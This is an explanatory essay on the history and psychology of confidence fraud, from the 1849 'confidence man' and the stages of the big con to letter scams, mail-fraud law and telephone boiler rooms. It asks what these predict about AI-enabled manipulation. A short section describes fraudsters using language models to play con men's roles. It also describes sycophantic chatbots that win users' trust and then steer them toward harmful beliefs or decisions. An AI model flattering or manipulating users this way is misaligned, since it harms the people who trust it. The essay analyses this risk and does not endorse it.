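# What the history of confidence fraud predicts about AI-enabled manipulation of users

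## What is a confidence game, and how do we know how one works?

A confidence game, or con, is a fraud in which the victim hands over money willingly because the swindler has first won their trust. Historians, sociologists and criminologists have studied cons for more than a century. Their work is newly useful because software can now hold the kind of conversation a con depends on. The term originated in the United States in the summer of 1849.

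On 8 July of that year, the New York Herald's *Arrest of the Confidence Man* described a man "of genteel appearance" who had been approaching strangers in the city's streets for some months. After talking with them briefly, he would ask, "have you confidence in me to trust me with your watch until to-morrow". His victims assumed he was an acquaintance they had forgotten, took the request for a joke, and let him walk off laughing with the watch. Thomas McDonald of Madison Street lost a gold lever watch worth $110 this way on 12 May. On 7 July, McDonald saw the man again in Liberty Street and found a policeman, who arrested him. The man was a repeat offender named William Thompson.

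According to the historian Karen Halttunen, cited in a Lost Museum Archive note accompanying the New York Herald article, such a trick could work because New York was growing fast, people met as strangers, and more of their wealth was in forms that could change hands quickly, such as paper money. By the 1860s, by a police estimate, one in ten professional criminals was a confidence man.

The law professors Jean Braucher and Barak Orbach went back to the record for a 2015 study and found that Thompson was a clumsy thief, though numerous earlier writers had called him a genius (abstract in Public Citizen's *Braucher & Orbach Article on Scamming*). Popik's *Confidence Man* traces the mistake to the Herald reporter James Houston, whose satire readers took literally. Within weeks, the *National Police Gazette* had coined "confidence game" from Houston's nickname for Thompson. The literature on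 cons therefore began by overstating a swindler's skill, and it has had some of that problem ever since.

### Theft, selling and the abuse of an office

*Con men and their enablers* (Huang and Orbach, 2018) defines confidence games as exploiting people's errors of judgement to bring about "voluntary exchanges that are not mutually beneficial". This Is Common Sense reproduces the passage in *Orbach & Huang*.

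A con differs from theft in that the victim hands over the property voluntarily. *Professional Theft* (1983), a review of research on career criminals, defines its subject as taking property without the victim's knowledge or consent. The victim of a con, whom swindlers call the mark, knows that the money is leaving and agrees to it, but lacks a true account of what they are agreeing to. The legal scholar Buell, in the *New York University Law Review*, describes the fraudster as someone who gets indirectly, by deception, what the law would not let them take directly. The linguist David Maurer reports in *The Big Con* (1940) that con men took pride in never having to steal.

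Ordinary selling is harder to distinguish from a con. Shopkeepers also flatter, hurry and exaggerate, and plenty of buyers regret what they bought. But a sale can leave both sides better off, because the goods exist in roughly the form the buyer believes. In a con, the victim gets nothing in return, and the swindler knows it. The law has never turned that difference into a precise rule. Blumenthal (2016), in *Humbug*, argues that nineteenth-century American fraud law was about as indeterminate as humbug itself, the showman's puffery that P. T. Barnum made famous. Buell thinks the law is deliberately vague because swindlers adapt. On this account, it amounts to little more than an order not to defraud, and courts have to study the facts of each encounter. Maurer goes further and holds that con men's methods "differ more in degree than in kind" from those of legitimate business, though that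 view probably suited the con men who were his informants.

A trustee who drains a client's account and an official who sells permits also betray trust, but they had that trust because of their posts before the abuse began, and the client or citizen often had no choice about dealing with them. A swindler holds no such post and has to create the trust, sometimes by pretending to hold one. The most famous con of the early twentieth century offered the mark a share in the profits from someone else's abuse of office, but both the office and the profits were fictitious.

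### The big con, stage by stage

Thompson's trick was a short con, which takes whatever the mark is carrying, in a single meeting. A big con lasts days or longer and sends the mark away to get more. Patterson Smith's *The Literature of Fraud and Swindling* gives the examples of emptying a bank account, selling bonds and mortgaging a ranch.

Maurer traces the growth of small swindles into large ones to a shop in Cheyenne, Wyoming. Ben Marks ran a crooked card game on the streets there after the railway arrived in 1867, but he had too many competitors, so he opened a Dollar Store with handsome goods in the window at a dollar apiece. When customers came in for a bargain, Marks steered them to the card tables inside, and the goods never left the shop. Over the next few decades, other swindlers developed the idea into the "big store", a fake betting shop or broker's office in which everyone except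 the mark was acting. These premises let swindlers take far more from each victim. Card-game crews had usually been satisfied with $25 to $200. Swindlers running the early stores, which were built around fixed prize fights, considered $5,000 an excellent haul, and by 1940 Maurer wrote that a store might take about $75,000 from one person. The critic Lucy Sante, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1999, advised readers to multiply all of Maurer's figures by at least ten.

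Maurer breaks the big con into ten steps, from finding a victim to keeping the law away. The steps are easiest to follow in the game called the wire. *The Big Con* (adiamond.me, 2023), a review of Maurer's book, retells the plot of that game in full.

The con started with the roper, who found the mark and brought him in. The roper worked trains and ocean liners, looked respectable, and could talk about anything in the news. He looked for a fellow traveller who had substantial money and was willing to join a plainly dishonest scheme. In Maurer's account, the first step is to locate and investigate such a person, and the second is to gain his confidence. At this stage the mark believed only that he had fallen in with good company, and nobody had asked him for money.

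In time the roper mentioned a friend, a disgruntled employee of the telegraph company Western Union. Betting shops received their race results by telegraph, and this friend could hold a result back for a few minutes, long enough for someone to bet on a horse that had already won. The friend was the inside man, who wins the mark's full trust and takes the money. The third step was steering the mark to him. The fourth was "telling the tale", in which the inside man explained how the scheme would make a profit.

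In that handover, the mark met the inside man through someone he already liked and who seemed to be on his side of the deal, so some of his trust in the roper carried over to a stranger. The tale also had to explain why anyone would share easy money with a man they had just met. In Maurer's account of the older prize-fight swindle, the roper posed as a millionaire's ill-used secretary who had arranged for his employer's fighter to lose. He claimed that he could not bet against his own employer and therefore needed an outsider with cash. Accepting a story like this made the mark a conspirator, which gave him his own reasons to keep quiet.

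The next step was the convincer, a small real gain that the con men let the mark make so that he would stake more. The roper and the mark waited by a pay phone across the street from the betting shop. The inside man rang with the name of a horse. The mark crossed over, put down $100, and a few minutes later collected $500. He had relied on other people's word until he tried the scheme himself and it paid. His win showed only that the shop paid out when its owners wanted it to, but nothing in the room suggested this to him. The manager, the gamblers and the man posting the results were all accomplices. The gamblers appeared to win thousands on every race, and their thick rolls of money had a hundred-dollar bill on the outside and ones in the middle.

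The five minutes' grace before the betting closed also mattered. Braucher and Orbach list time among the core elements of scamming because swindlers use it to corner people when they will probably choose badly. Some crews also deliberately stopped the mark from placing his first bet, a device called the "shut-out". Sante explains that it was meant to increase his desire and recklessness.

The crew next worked out how much money the mark could raise, a step called the breakdown, and put him "on the send", which meant sending him home to get it. He could be out of their sight for days or weeks, among people who might have talked him out of the bet, but he could hardly consult them without admitting that he planned to cheat a bookmaker. When he returned, he staked everything at ten to one on a last bet he thought was certain to win. In the eighth step, the touch, a staged miscommunication between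 the inside man and the roper put the money on the wrong horse. Because the loss looked like a blunder, the mark still believed in the scheme and thought he had been unlucky in his partners.

The con men then had to get rid of the mark. In the wire, the inside man and the roper would quarrel over whose fault the loss was, and the inside man would often fire blanks at the roper, who collapsed in a mess of chicken blood. The mark, believing he was an accomplice to murder, was glad to be hurried onto a train. Con men also had a gentler method, "cooling out" the mark, which the sociologist Erving Goffman later made famous. Maurer's tenth and last step is the fix, protection bought from police or officials.

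The inside man did most of this work. Maurer's definition, which biblio-excerptise's *The American Confidence Man* quotes from the book's 1974 enlarged edition, requires a "superb knowledge of psychology" and control of the mark over days or weeks. He had to play a role and improvise as the con went on, because the mark was the only participant who wasn't following a plan.

A stock-market version from Denver followed the same order of events, but the details differed. *Anatomy Of A Con* reconstructs it from what Len Reamey told Van Cise, who recorded it in the book *Fighting the Underworld*. The Denver gang didn't ask the mark to invest anything at first. Its inside man, the "spieler", put up the stakes, and the mark won with them until a clerk counted what looked like $62,000 into his hands. The roper then blundered at the counter, and the clerk took the money back on a technicality until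 each man could show that he could have covered a $20,000 loss. By this point the mark was trying to recover a fortune he regarded as his, rather than deciding whether to gamble. The spieler also took him aside, complained about the roper's stupidity and asked him to keep an eye on the man, so the mark believed he was supervising the roper, who was in fact part of the gang.

### How good is the evidence?

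Most of what we know about how confidence games work comes from swindlers. Maurer, an English professor who collected criminal slang, found that he could not define con men's terms without describing their work. He learned about that work by talking to them. He compared himself to an anthropologist living with a tribe, and said that he began by determining "who the good professionals are". This approach gave him access nobody else had, but it also meant that he chose his informants for their success.

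No one can check Maurer's notes either. Sante reports that Maurer's will asked for his whole archive to be destroyed, to protect the criminals who had written to him. Maurer says that he suppressed some material, disguised certain people, and attributed some episodes to men who had no part in them, partly on a lawyer's advice. He insists that the changes are superficial and leave the general principles true, and he may be right. Publishers Weekly's *The Big Con* (1999) notes that he retells the swindles "complete with suggested dialogue", so the speeches are best read as illustration.

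The other classic, *The professional thief* (Conwell and Sutherland, 1937), is narrower still, because Edwin Sutherland, one of the founders of American criminology, based it on the testimony of one man. Chicago Distribution Center's *Chic Conwell* identifies the pseudonymous "Chic Conwell" as probably a Chicago criminal known as Broadway Jones, and a library catalogue gives his death as 1933, four years before publication. Conwell described pickpockets and shoplifters as well as con men, and Sutherland added comments. Gerber (2015), in *Sutherland, Edwin H., The Professional Thief*, credits the book with a lasting place in criminology, chiefly through its link to Sutherland's theory of differential association, which holds that people learn crime from the company they keep. The book is valuable evidence of how a trade passes on its skills, but it cannot show how typical Conwell was.

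Boasting and survivorship bias therefore distort these accounts. Sante detects boasting in Maurer's informants, one of whom recalled that marks were once so thick in Florida that "you had to kick them out of your way". Survivorship bias arises because the men who lived to describe the game had done well at it, and they remembered the swindles that worked. In adiamond.me's retelling, the mark sent home for his savings "invariably" returned with them. That can't be statistically right, because some marks must have told a brother or a banker and stayed at home, and they left few stories behind. Maurer's statement that roughly ninety per cent of victims never complained is similarly weak. He got it from con men and police officials, who had no way to count people who stayed silent.

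Maurer's claim that "you can't cheat an honest man", the most quoted in the tradition, deserves the same suspicion. He makes the mark's own dishonesty the rule for all confidence games, big and little. This suits swindlers, because it makes the victim a fellow crook who deserved the loss. It also fails on the case that gave the confidence man his name. Nothing in the Herald's story suggests that Thomas McDonald, who lent a man his watch, was trying to cheat anybody. The sounder reading is that the wire and its relatives exploited greed for crooked money, and that other cons exploit other things.

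Court records provide a partial check on Maurer's account. *People v. Tompkins*, a 1906 decision of the New York Court of Appeals, describes the wire thirty-four years before Maurer published. According to the indictment, Charles Tompkins and his associates told a man named Felix that Tompkins worked for Western Union and could get race results in advance. Felix went to the betting shop Tompkins recommended, backed the horse he named, and lost $50,000. Tompkins was convicted of grand larceny, but the trial court set the conviction aside because under New York law nobody could be convicted of tricking a person who had parted with property for an illegal purpose. The appeal judges thought the rule was out of date, noting that only Wisconsin shared it and at least twelve states had rejected it. They urged the legislature to change it but let Tompkins go.

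That is good corroboration of the plot, of the inside man's part in it, and of Maurer's remark that a mark who complained virtually had to confess to a crime. It does not show how often the game succeeded, since a case reached court only if the victim complained and the police acted. The Denver account adds a second source outside Maurer's circle, though it also starts with an insider's description of the trade. Victims' own stories are polished too. One swindled rancher posed as a mark again to catch the men who had robbed him, and then wrote a memoir. In *A victim turns the tables on con men*, a Christian Science Monitor interview about the case, the speaker calls him a great storyteller who came to see all storytelling as "a kind of swindle".

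These sources had different reasons to distort the truth, yet they agree on the order of events: a friendly stranger, a second person with a secret, a small win, a trip home to fetch the victim's savings, and a loss that looks like an accident. That sequence is reliable enough to build on, unlike the success rates and the portraits of swindlers as masters of human nature.

### Where AI comes in

A large language model is an AI system trained to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. With further training, partly on people's judgements of its answers, it can hold a conversation on almost any subject. A chatbot is a product built on such a model, to which a company adds a screen to type into, standing instructions about how to behave, and often a memory of earlier conversations. An AI agent is a model set up to take actions over many steps, such as searching for information, sending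 messages or making payments, with little or no human approval along the way. A chatbot and an agent can use the same model.

AI bears on the history of cons in two ways. In the first, a fraudster uses a model as a tool. A person still wants and takes the money, but software might handle the roper's small talk, supply the inside man's weeks of attention, and replace the crowd of actors who made the fake betting shop look busy. Those jobs once required dozens of skilled people in one city, and a fraudster who no longer needs them could reach far more marks.

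The other case involves no swindler. Models can show sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them. A sycophantic chatbot may gain a person's trust over months of agreeable talk and then encourage a belief or decision that harms them, though nobody planned this or collects what the person loses. This is not strictly a confidence game, which requires someone who wins trust in order to abuse it. But the person's experience could be much like a mark's, with trust built up in private, small rewards along the way, and a ready explanation for every setback. Fraud leaves evidence in payments and complaints, whereas detecting a chatbot's influence requires looking at what its user comes to believe and do.

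## Why do sensible people hand over their money?

Con men's own answer was that "you can't cheat an honest man". That is true of some cons, but the case of Thomas McDonald and his watch shows that it isn't true of all of them. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) describes both kinds of con. Frank Stajano is a computer security researcher at Cambridge. Paul Wilson is a conjuror who staged hundreds of cons on unsuspecting people for the BBC television series *The Real Hustle*, whose crew filmed with hidden cameras and then gave the money back.

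In one of these cons, a woman phones a pub to say she has lost a diamond ring there and will pay £200 to whoever found it. A customer has the ring. The barman tells him that the reward is £20, haggles, and gives him £50 from the till, expecting to keep the difference. The ring cost £5, and the woman never calls back. The barman would have lost nothing if he had let the woman and the customer settle the reward directly. But the programme also fooled a delivery driver who was not trying to cheat anyone. He read a notice on a warehouse door, phoned the number on it, and handed £10,000 worth of televisions to two men dressed as staff. The saying holds only for cons that offer the mark a dishonest profit. Maurer's informants specialised in those cons, which is probably why they thought it was true of people in general.

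### Believing by default

According to the truth-default theory that American communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, people accept what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. They start to consider it only when something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive for lying, a shifty manner, an inconsistent story, or a warning from someone else. Levine thinks this is a good policy. Most people seldom lie and a few lie a great deal, so a person who believes by default is usually right and occasionally deceived.

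People are bad at spotting lies even when they try. In the usual experiment, subjects watch recordings of strangers, about half of them lying, and judge whether each one is telling the truth. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from more than 24,000 such judges and found an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The judges got 61% of the truths right but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards belief. If nine speakers in ten were honest, the same judges would score about 60% overall and still miss more than half of the lies. The judges have an advantage over a con's mark because they know to look for lies, but they are at a disadvantage because they have no money at risk and cannot ask questions or check anything.

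Many parts of the wire, the fake betting-shop game, seem designed to keep the mark from becoming suspicious. They include the inside man's tale and the guilty secret that stopped the mark from asking anyone's advice.

Levine's theory explains why almost anybody can fall for a con, but it does much less to explain why most people who meet a swindler don't. A stranger who offers or demands money has an obvious motive for lying, and in surveys the great majority of people approached this way do nothing. So a swindler has to make the approach seem ordinary, or make the mark want his story to be true, before he can benefit much from people's default assumption that others are honest.

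### Seven principles from the street

Stajano and Wilson looked for recurring behaviour among victims to try to work out how swindlers get sensible people to hand over their money. They arrived at seven principles, four of which, in their basic form, a swindler can apply using only words.

They call one of these need and greed. Once a swindler knows what someone badly wants, that person is easy to lead. They first called it greed, but changed the name because a person facing bankruptcy or an operation who answers an email about a Nigerian fortune is desperate rather than greedy. The Texas rancher James Norfleet lost $20,000 and, soon afterwards, another $25,000, by which time he presumably also wanted to recover the first sum. Skeptic cites him as proof that the same person can fall for the same con twice.

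The dishonesty principle keeps the true part of the con men's saying. Victor Lustig, who "sold" the Eiffel Tower to a scrap dealer in 1925, also sold a machine that supposedly made hundred-dollar bills, at about one a day. It produced one or two and then stopped, which gave Lustig a two-day start. His customers could hardly go to the police, because they had bought the machine to counterfeit money. A modern victim told the BBC programme that he had lost £20,000 on "cancelled" banknotes and a liquid that would supposedly clean them. The police told him that this happened all the time and that few people reported it.

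Other frauds work because the victim is kind. William Thompson got watches from men who were too polite to refuse someone who seemed to know them. In Stajano and Wilson's example, a woman asks passers-by to change a tyre, asks to sit in their car to keep warm, and then drives off in it.

The fourth principle is time. People who must decide quickly stop comparing their options and rely on a rough rule or a feeling. Braucher and Orbach, in the abstract that Public Citizen reproduces, call it a folly to assume that either consumers or scammers are rational. The wire's mark had a few minutes to decide, but Thompson's victims had only seconds because an apparent acquaintance stood waiting for an answer. Stajano and Wilson note that even when a con takes months to build up, the final demand comes with a deadline.

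The other three principles originally depended more on people and places. The clearest case is what Stajano and Wilson call the herd principle, which is that suspicious people relax when everyone around them seems to be taking the same risk. The fake betting shop needed a roomful of actors for this. Three-card monte, the street game of finding the winning card, also needs accomplices, so most of the other players work for the operator. Wilson, who has watched many of these crews, says they never pay a mark. If a mark keeps picking the right card, an accomplice outbids him. Online, one person with several accounts can pose as the whole crowd, and Stajano and Wilson give fake reviews and "sock-puppet" commenters as examples.

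They call obedience to authority social compliance. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Art of the Con* (2017) describes how nineteen wounded men came aboard the warship *Cayuga* during the Korean War. The crew sent for Dr Cyr, supposedly the only man on board with a medical qualification. He was really Ferdinand Demara, an impostor who had never finished high school. People believed him mostly because of his position on the ship, and a uniform can have the same effect on the street. Wilson once played a policeman, ordered a mark to stay in his seat, and left. The man sat there for more than twenty minutes. An impostor can also convey authority by voice alone. The hacker Kevin Mitnick described convincing a police agency over the telephone that he was an officer, which he could do because he knew its jargon, its procedures and the right numbers.

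Distraction, the last of the seven, is the method conjurors use. In the wire, the staged shooting at the end took the mark's mind off his money. Physical tricks such as pickpocketing and card-switching require a swindler in the room, and often an accomplice, but a swindler can also distract someone by letter. In advance-fee fraud, where the mark pays fee after fee to release a fortune that never comes, the promised sum distracts him from the fees.

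All this evidence comes from a BBC television programme. Stajano and Wilson ran no controlled experiment, and they do not report how many marks refused. One mark at a fake recruitment agency declined to fill in anything that could compromise her, because she worked with the police helping fraud victims. The producer cut her from the programme over Wilson's protests. Viewers saw few marks who refused, and Maurer's evidence has a similar bias because his informants remembered the marks who paid.

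The list isn't stable either. Stajano and Wilson (2011), the shorter journal version of the 2009 report, replaced "deception" with kindness. They had also nearly left out time, which they first took for a trick of the trade. By 2011 they were saying that the particular principles mattered less than the existence of a small set.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini had earlier listed six principles of persuasion after doing undercover research among salespeople. People return favours, stick to their commitments, follow the crowd, obey authority, say yes to those they like, and want what is scarce. Stajano and Wilson don't list liking or commitment separately among their seven principles, probably because they studied short cons, which leave little time for a friendship to grow or for one payment to lead to the next.

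### What victims say the swindler did

Victims' reports offer a rough check on these lists. Wen, Ogot and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud*, collected 10,994 reports from eight public sources and used a language model to check each one for eleven tactics. Two people labelled 228 of the reports, and the model's labels matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other's. The table gives the percentage of reports in which the model found six of the tactics. Spoofing here means posing as a bank, agency or company, and sextortion usually means threatening to publish intimate images.

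| Tactic | Spoofing and phishing | Sextortion | Cryptocurrency investment | Other business and investment | Romance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 73.5 | 2.6 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Threats | 26.4 | 81.3 | 14.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Deadline or time pressure | 20.9 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 12.7 |
| Friendship, flattery or romance | 3.4 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| Other people's apparent success | 0.9 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 33.2 | 0.7 |
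| Escalating demands or new fees | 7.1 | 48.9 | 58.5 | 40.5 | 30.5 |

The low figures may be unreliable. The model detected emotional bonding in only 4.9% of romance scams, which can't be right. Either victims didn't mention it or the model missed it. The differences between columns are more reliable, and they are evidence against any single explanation of why people pay. Someone posing as a bank relies on authority, often in one encounter, while a sextortionist makes little use of it.

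Escalating demands appear in at least 30% of reports for every type in the table except spoofing. They rely on Cialdini's commitment principle, the one that short street cons rarely have time to use. Deadlines appear in at most about a fifth of reports of any type. Time pressure may therefore matter less in slow frauds than Braucher and Orbach's emphasis on it suggests, although victims also tend to be vague about time pressure.

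### Who falls for what

If some people were simply gullible, the same groups should lose out in every kind of fraud. In *The Age of Fraud*, the law professor James Toomey (2023) tested the common assumption that older people are the most vulnerable. In spring 2021, he surveyed 364 Americans aged 65 and over and 388 aged about 25 to 35 online, asking whether anyone had tried any of four common pandemic scams, or any other scam, on them and how they had responded. About half of each group had encountered at least one scam, but 12% of the younger group had engaged with a scammer, compared with 4% of the older group.

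For the four named scams, "engaged" meant clicking a link, giving personal information or paying, so it includes first steps that often led to no loss. Of the 23 younger people who responded to an offer of early vaccination, only seven knew of any harm that followed. The vaccine scam also accounts for much of the gap between the groups. Younger Americans generally had to wait longer for a vaccine, and 15% of them had received such an offer, compared with 4% of the older group. Without that scam, the engagement rates fall to 8% and 3%. For scams outside the four that Toomey named, the groups hardly differed, at 4% and 3%.

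The older respondents did best against the message that a bank account had been locked. Twenty-nine per cent had received it and none had responded. Some told Toomey that they never click on links from unknown senders, or that they assume everything is a scam. People who follow a rule like that no longer apply Levine's default to a whole class of messages, so they don't need to be good at spotting lies. But Toomey's sample probably makes older people look better at avoiding scams than they are. People over 65 who take paid surveys online tend to be healthy, well educated and comfortable with computers, and few of his respondents were over 80.

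When older people lose money, they lose more. Among people who reported losses in 2024 to the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, the median loss was about $417 for those in their twenties and $1,000 for those in their seventies, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The FTC puts the median above $1,600 for people aged 80 and over. AARP attributes the difference partly to older people having more to lose. Older people also report losing money less often than the young. The Active Age's *Scams against older adults have quadrupled since 2020* cites the FTC's caution that this may mean they avoid losses better, or only that they more often report scams that failed. The FTC's finding is compatible with Toomey's, because Toomey's concerns who responds to a first approach and the FTC's concerns how much people lose once a fraud has succeeded.

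The effect of age varies widely between types of fraud. In 2024, people aged 60 and over were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to fake technical support, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. But in a 2016 British survey that Toomey cites, fraud overall was most common among people aged 45 to 54, at 7.9%, compared with 5.0% of those aged 16 to 24 and 4.0% of those aged 75 and over.

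The size of the loss depends far more on the kind of fraud than on the victim's age. Fraud.org's *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* gives a median reported loss of $30,000 for cryptocurrency and investment schemes, about sixty times the FTC's 2024 median for all frauds. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different sets of complaints.

Surveys of whether people have ever lost money to fraud are a poor guide to how susceptibility to fraud changes with age, because older people have had more years in which to be defrauded. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026) reports that 41% of people aged 50 and over have lost money this way, compared with 38% of all adults. The extra years alone could explain that gap.

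Investment fraud has its own victim profile. In *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (2020), Marguerite DeLiema, Doug Shadel and Karla Pak compared just over 200 known victims with about 800 other American investors. The victims traded shares more often and had more often bought investments through cold calls, emails, television advertisements or free-meal seminars. They also cared more about wealth and possessions. Because the researchers questioned the victims after their losses, the comparison can't settle what caused what, but it points to habits that bring people into contact with sellers.

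Cleverness seems to help less than one might expect. In Toomey's data, education made no significant difference once he allowed for age and other factors. People who trusted others, had a diagnosis of mental illness or feared fraud were more likely to have engaged with a scam, though the fear may well have come afterward. Toomey also describes an experiment in which Emily Mueller and colleagues showed investment-fraud pitches to 281 people recruited online. Those over 64 were less susceptible than younger participants. Emotional intelligence predicted who would fall for the pitches, but cognitive ability did not. Swindlers themselves often make good marks, according to Farnam Street, probably in part because they are overconfident.

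Several studies that Toomey reviews, however, link declining cognition in old age to greater susceptibility, even in people without dementia. Serious impairment surely matters, but the case that intelligence or schooling strongly protects healthy adults is weak.

Victims' circumstances explain more than foolishness does. The writer Maria Konnikova, whose book on con artists Scientific American reviewed, argues that nearly anyone can be a good mark in the right circumstances, and that people are most vulnerable when they are upset or flustered. The vaccine offer, for example, suited people who were still waiting for a vaccine. In an interview reproduced in Access JCA's *Here's Why You Are Constantly Fighting Off Scammers*, DeLiema says that fraud organisations test versions of a message against each other, as marketing departments do. They would have little reason to pay for this testing if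 they only needed to find foolish people.

If this is right, education and intelligence should protect people only a little. A swindler should gain more from fitting the story to someone's current situation than from looking for gullible people. The same message should work much better when it arrives while the reader is waiting for something like it. Someone who laughs at a lottery email may still pay a caller who seems to be from the bank.

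## What happened to fraud when the post, the telephone and email arrived?

Fitting a story to one person takes work, and the crew of a fake betting shop could target only a few people at a time. The post, the telephone and email each made it easier for swindlers to reach strangers. If new technology transforms fraud, these three should show how. Swindlers told one story by letter in the nineteenth century and by email at the end of the twentieth, which makes the comparison easier.

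### The prisoner's letters

In February 1872 an English newspaper, the Shields Daily Gazette, printed a warning on behalf of Eugénie, the former Empress of the French. For months, people in several parts of Europe had been getting letters in French, Spanish or German from a Spaniard who claimed to have served in her household. He wrote that he had hidden a box of her jewels and banknotes in Spain before the authorities there jailed him for political reasons, and that he would share it with anyone who sent the money he needed to get out. *When Spain Was Nigeria* (Beach Combing, 2015) reprints the warning. By then the letter writers were in fact in prison in Madrid, on other charges, and were still sending letters. Almost everyone who received one told the Empress. Some recipients sent the money at once and said they wanted her to have her property back.

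People came to call this advance-fee fraud the Spanish Prisoner. By 1874 swindlers were using a version aimed at businesses, usually asking for four or five hundred francs, and the Swiss government had warned against it in its official gazette.

*Proto-Spam* (The Appendix, 2013), by the historian Robert Whitaker, draws on letters of this kind in British Foreign Office and police files. In 1905 Paul Webb, a London shopkeeper, received a letter from a "Luis Ramos", who said he was dying in a military prison in Barcelona. Ramos claimed to have £37,000 in an English bank, a receipt for it in a secret drawer of his confiscated luggage, and a fourteen-year-old daughter who needed help. Webb telegraphed the prison chaplain whom Ramos had named as a go-between. Ramos wrote again, begging Webb not to alert the authorities because this would endanger the girl, and later said he had made Webb her guardian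 in his will. The chaplain confirmed the story in a different hand, on what looked like church notepaper. After almost a month's silence, he wrote that Ramos had died and enclosed the will, a death certificate and a newspaper notice. This was the sixth letter and the first to include a price, which was £59. Webb took the correspondence to the police.

This fraud has most of the parts of the big con. A stranger tells a story, a second person vouches for it, and the need for secrecy keeps the mark from asking for advice. It lacks the convincer, the small sum a mark is allowed to win, presumably because a man in prison can't easily arrange that. The forged papers had to persuade the mark instead.

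It was also a lot of work. Margaret McAllister, in Scotland, got her first letter in the middle of January and paid £60 by cheque. The seventh letter, dated 13 February, acknowledged her payment. A swindler who kept up several of these correspondences by hand made mistakes. Ramos sent Webb a letter addressed to a Thomas McGill, and he wrote to a man who had been dead for more than twenty years.

Distance made up for some of this. Mary Sophia Vooght, who had heard from a different prisoner, grew suspicious and wrote to a magistrate in Murcia. The fake chaplain replied instead, saying that someone had handed him her letter, and she then sent him £115. Whitaker suspects that some of the swindlers worked for the post office. When Vooght went to the police, they told her they could only forward her papers to the British ambassador in Madrid. The embassy warned that people at the addresses on such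 letters often knew nothing about the fraud.

Better communication sometimes made fraud harder. *The Deep History of Email Scams* (The Appendix, 2013) quotes a New York Times article about the letters, an article that it dates to 1910 and Priceonomics dates to 1898. The newspaper said that Havana had once been a common place to send them from but no longer was, "probably because communication with it is so frequent and easy." By then an American could check a story from Cuba, so the swindlers had to place the prisoner somewhere letters could come from but too far away for anyone to make enquiries.

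The letters changed when writing them became easier. From 1897 the directory *Who's Who* printed fuller biographies of prominent people in Britain, with their addresses. In the 1930s and 1940s a "Vincente Olivier" of Mexico City used it and a typewriter to send dozens of letters to officers, ministers and company directors. He avoided writing to people who had died, but his letters were hurried and only occasionally included the long narratives and forged documents that Ramos had supplied.

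### Six years to make it a crime

In the United States, swindlers used the post to sell tickets for prizes that never came. By 1865 the public was heavily affected, according to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *History of the Mail Fraud Statute*. *Uncovering the Legislative Histories of the Early Mail Fraud Statutes* (Abrams, 2021) brought to light a letter of February 1866 from Joseph Ware, the solicitor of the Post Office Department. Ware complained about a New York firm that collected the names of country people, mailed them circulars for a fraudulent prize scheme, and took in large sums every day. When customers asked about their prizes, the firm blamed the post. Ware thought that these schemes were cheap and successful only because of the mail, since advertising in newspapers would involve considerable expense and perhaps prosecution in some states. Few state laws covered what the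 swindlers did by post, because the offence of false pretences did not extend to broken promises.

In 1868 Congress declared lottery circulars unlawful but set no penalty. The bill had contained one until legislators struck it out, and Abrams thinks lottery supporters were probably responsible. Postal workers were also reluctant to hold letters back, according to the Postal Inspection Service, because an 1836 law threatened them with harsh punishment for detaining mail unlawfully. In June 1872, more than six years after Ware's letter, Congress passed a mail-fraud statute with penalties of up to $500 and eighteen months in prison. Abrams argues that the statute was mainly meant to protect the Post Office, and Congress removed the language reflecting that purpose only in 1909.

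The Post Office also had a quicker remedy, the fraud order. When a firm was under such an order, the Post Office returned letters addressed to it with a mark of public shame on them, and did not deliver the firm's own letters. This stopped both the firm's pitches and its customers' payments without a trial. *The Enduring Dilemmas of Antifraud Regulation*, the first chapter of Balleisen's *Fraud: An American History from Barnum to Madoff*, describes an order issued against Richard Sears's mail-order firm two weeks before Christmas in 1894. Sears got the order lifted. Other businesses complained that they had no chance to defend themselves, and such complaints led to formal hearings, which slowed enforcement.

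Balleisen's history deals with firms that cheated their customers and investors, and mostly leaves out classic cons such as advance-fee fraud. In a companion essay, *A Brief Consideration of Primary Sources and Methods*, Balleisen (2018) estimates that only a small fraction of fraud allegations ever led to formal proceedings, and many victims made no allegation at all. Where regulation did restrain fraud, it often worked more by changing ordinary business practice than by frightening people. What the law achieved against firms may therefore not carry over to classic cons, since a shop that exaggerates its discounts can reform, but a man who pretends to be dying in Barcelona has no honest business to go back to.

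### The telephone sales floor

A boiler room is a sales floor where callers sell worthless investments, prizes or other goods by telephone. Our best source on the people who work in them is *The Origins, Pursuits and Careers of Telemarketing Predators* (Shover and Coffey, 2002), for which two sociologists interviewed 47 Americans convicted of telemarketing fraud. The interviewees were volunteers with strong reasons to make excuses, but unlike Maurer, the sociologists could check much of what they heard, because they had court background reports on 37 of the 47.

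The larger operations divided the work much as the big con did. Sales agents called people on "mooch lists", which they bought from firms that compiled consumer data. They read from a script that included answers to likely objections, dropped the cautious and the uninterested, and passed promising people to a "closer", who was more experienced and better paid. The best closers were "reloaders", who kept in touch with past victims and persuaded them to send more money. One said, "I wanted to sell these people ten times."

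The telephone made the con much faster. One man remembered making $250 in about eight and a half minutes, while Ramos's chaplain had needed most of a month to get McAllister's £60. But somebody had to be on the line the whole time, and such people were expensive. Most of the interviewees said they earned between $100,000 and $250,000 a year.

A room full of callers is also easier for the police to find than someone writing letters. The old boiler rooms became less common because they attracted the police. Smaller "rip and tear" crews replaced some of them, working in a town for a few days or weeks and leaving before the authorities noticed. Other boiler rooms moved abroad. Telephone swindlers therefore had to move to get the distance from the police that letter-writers had from the start.

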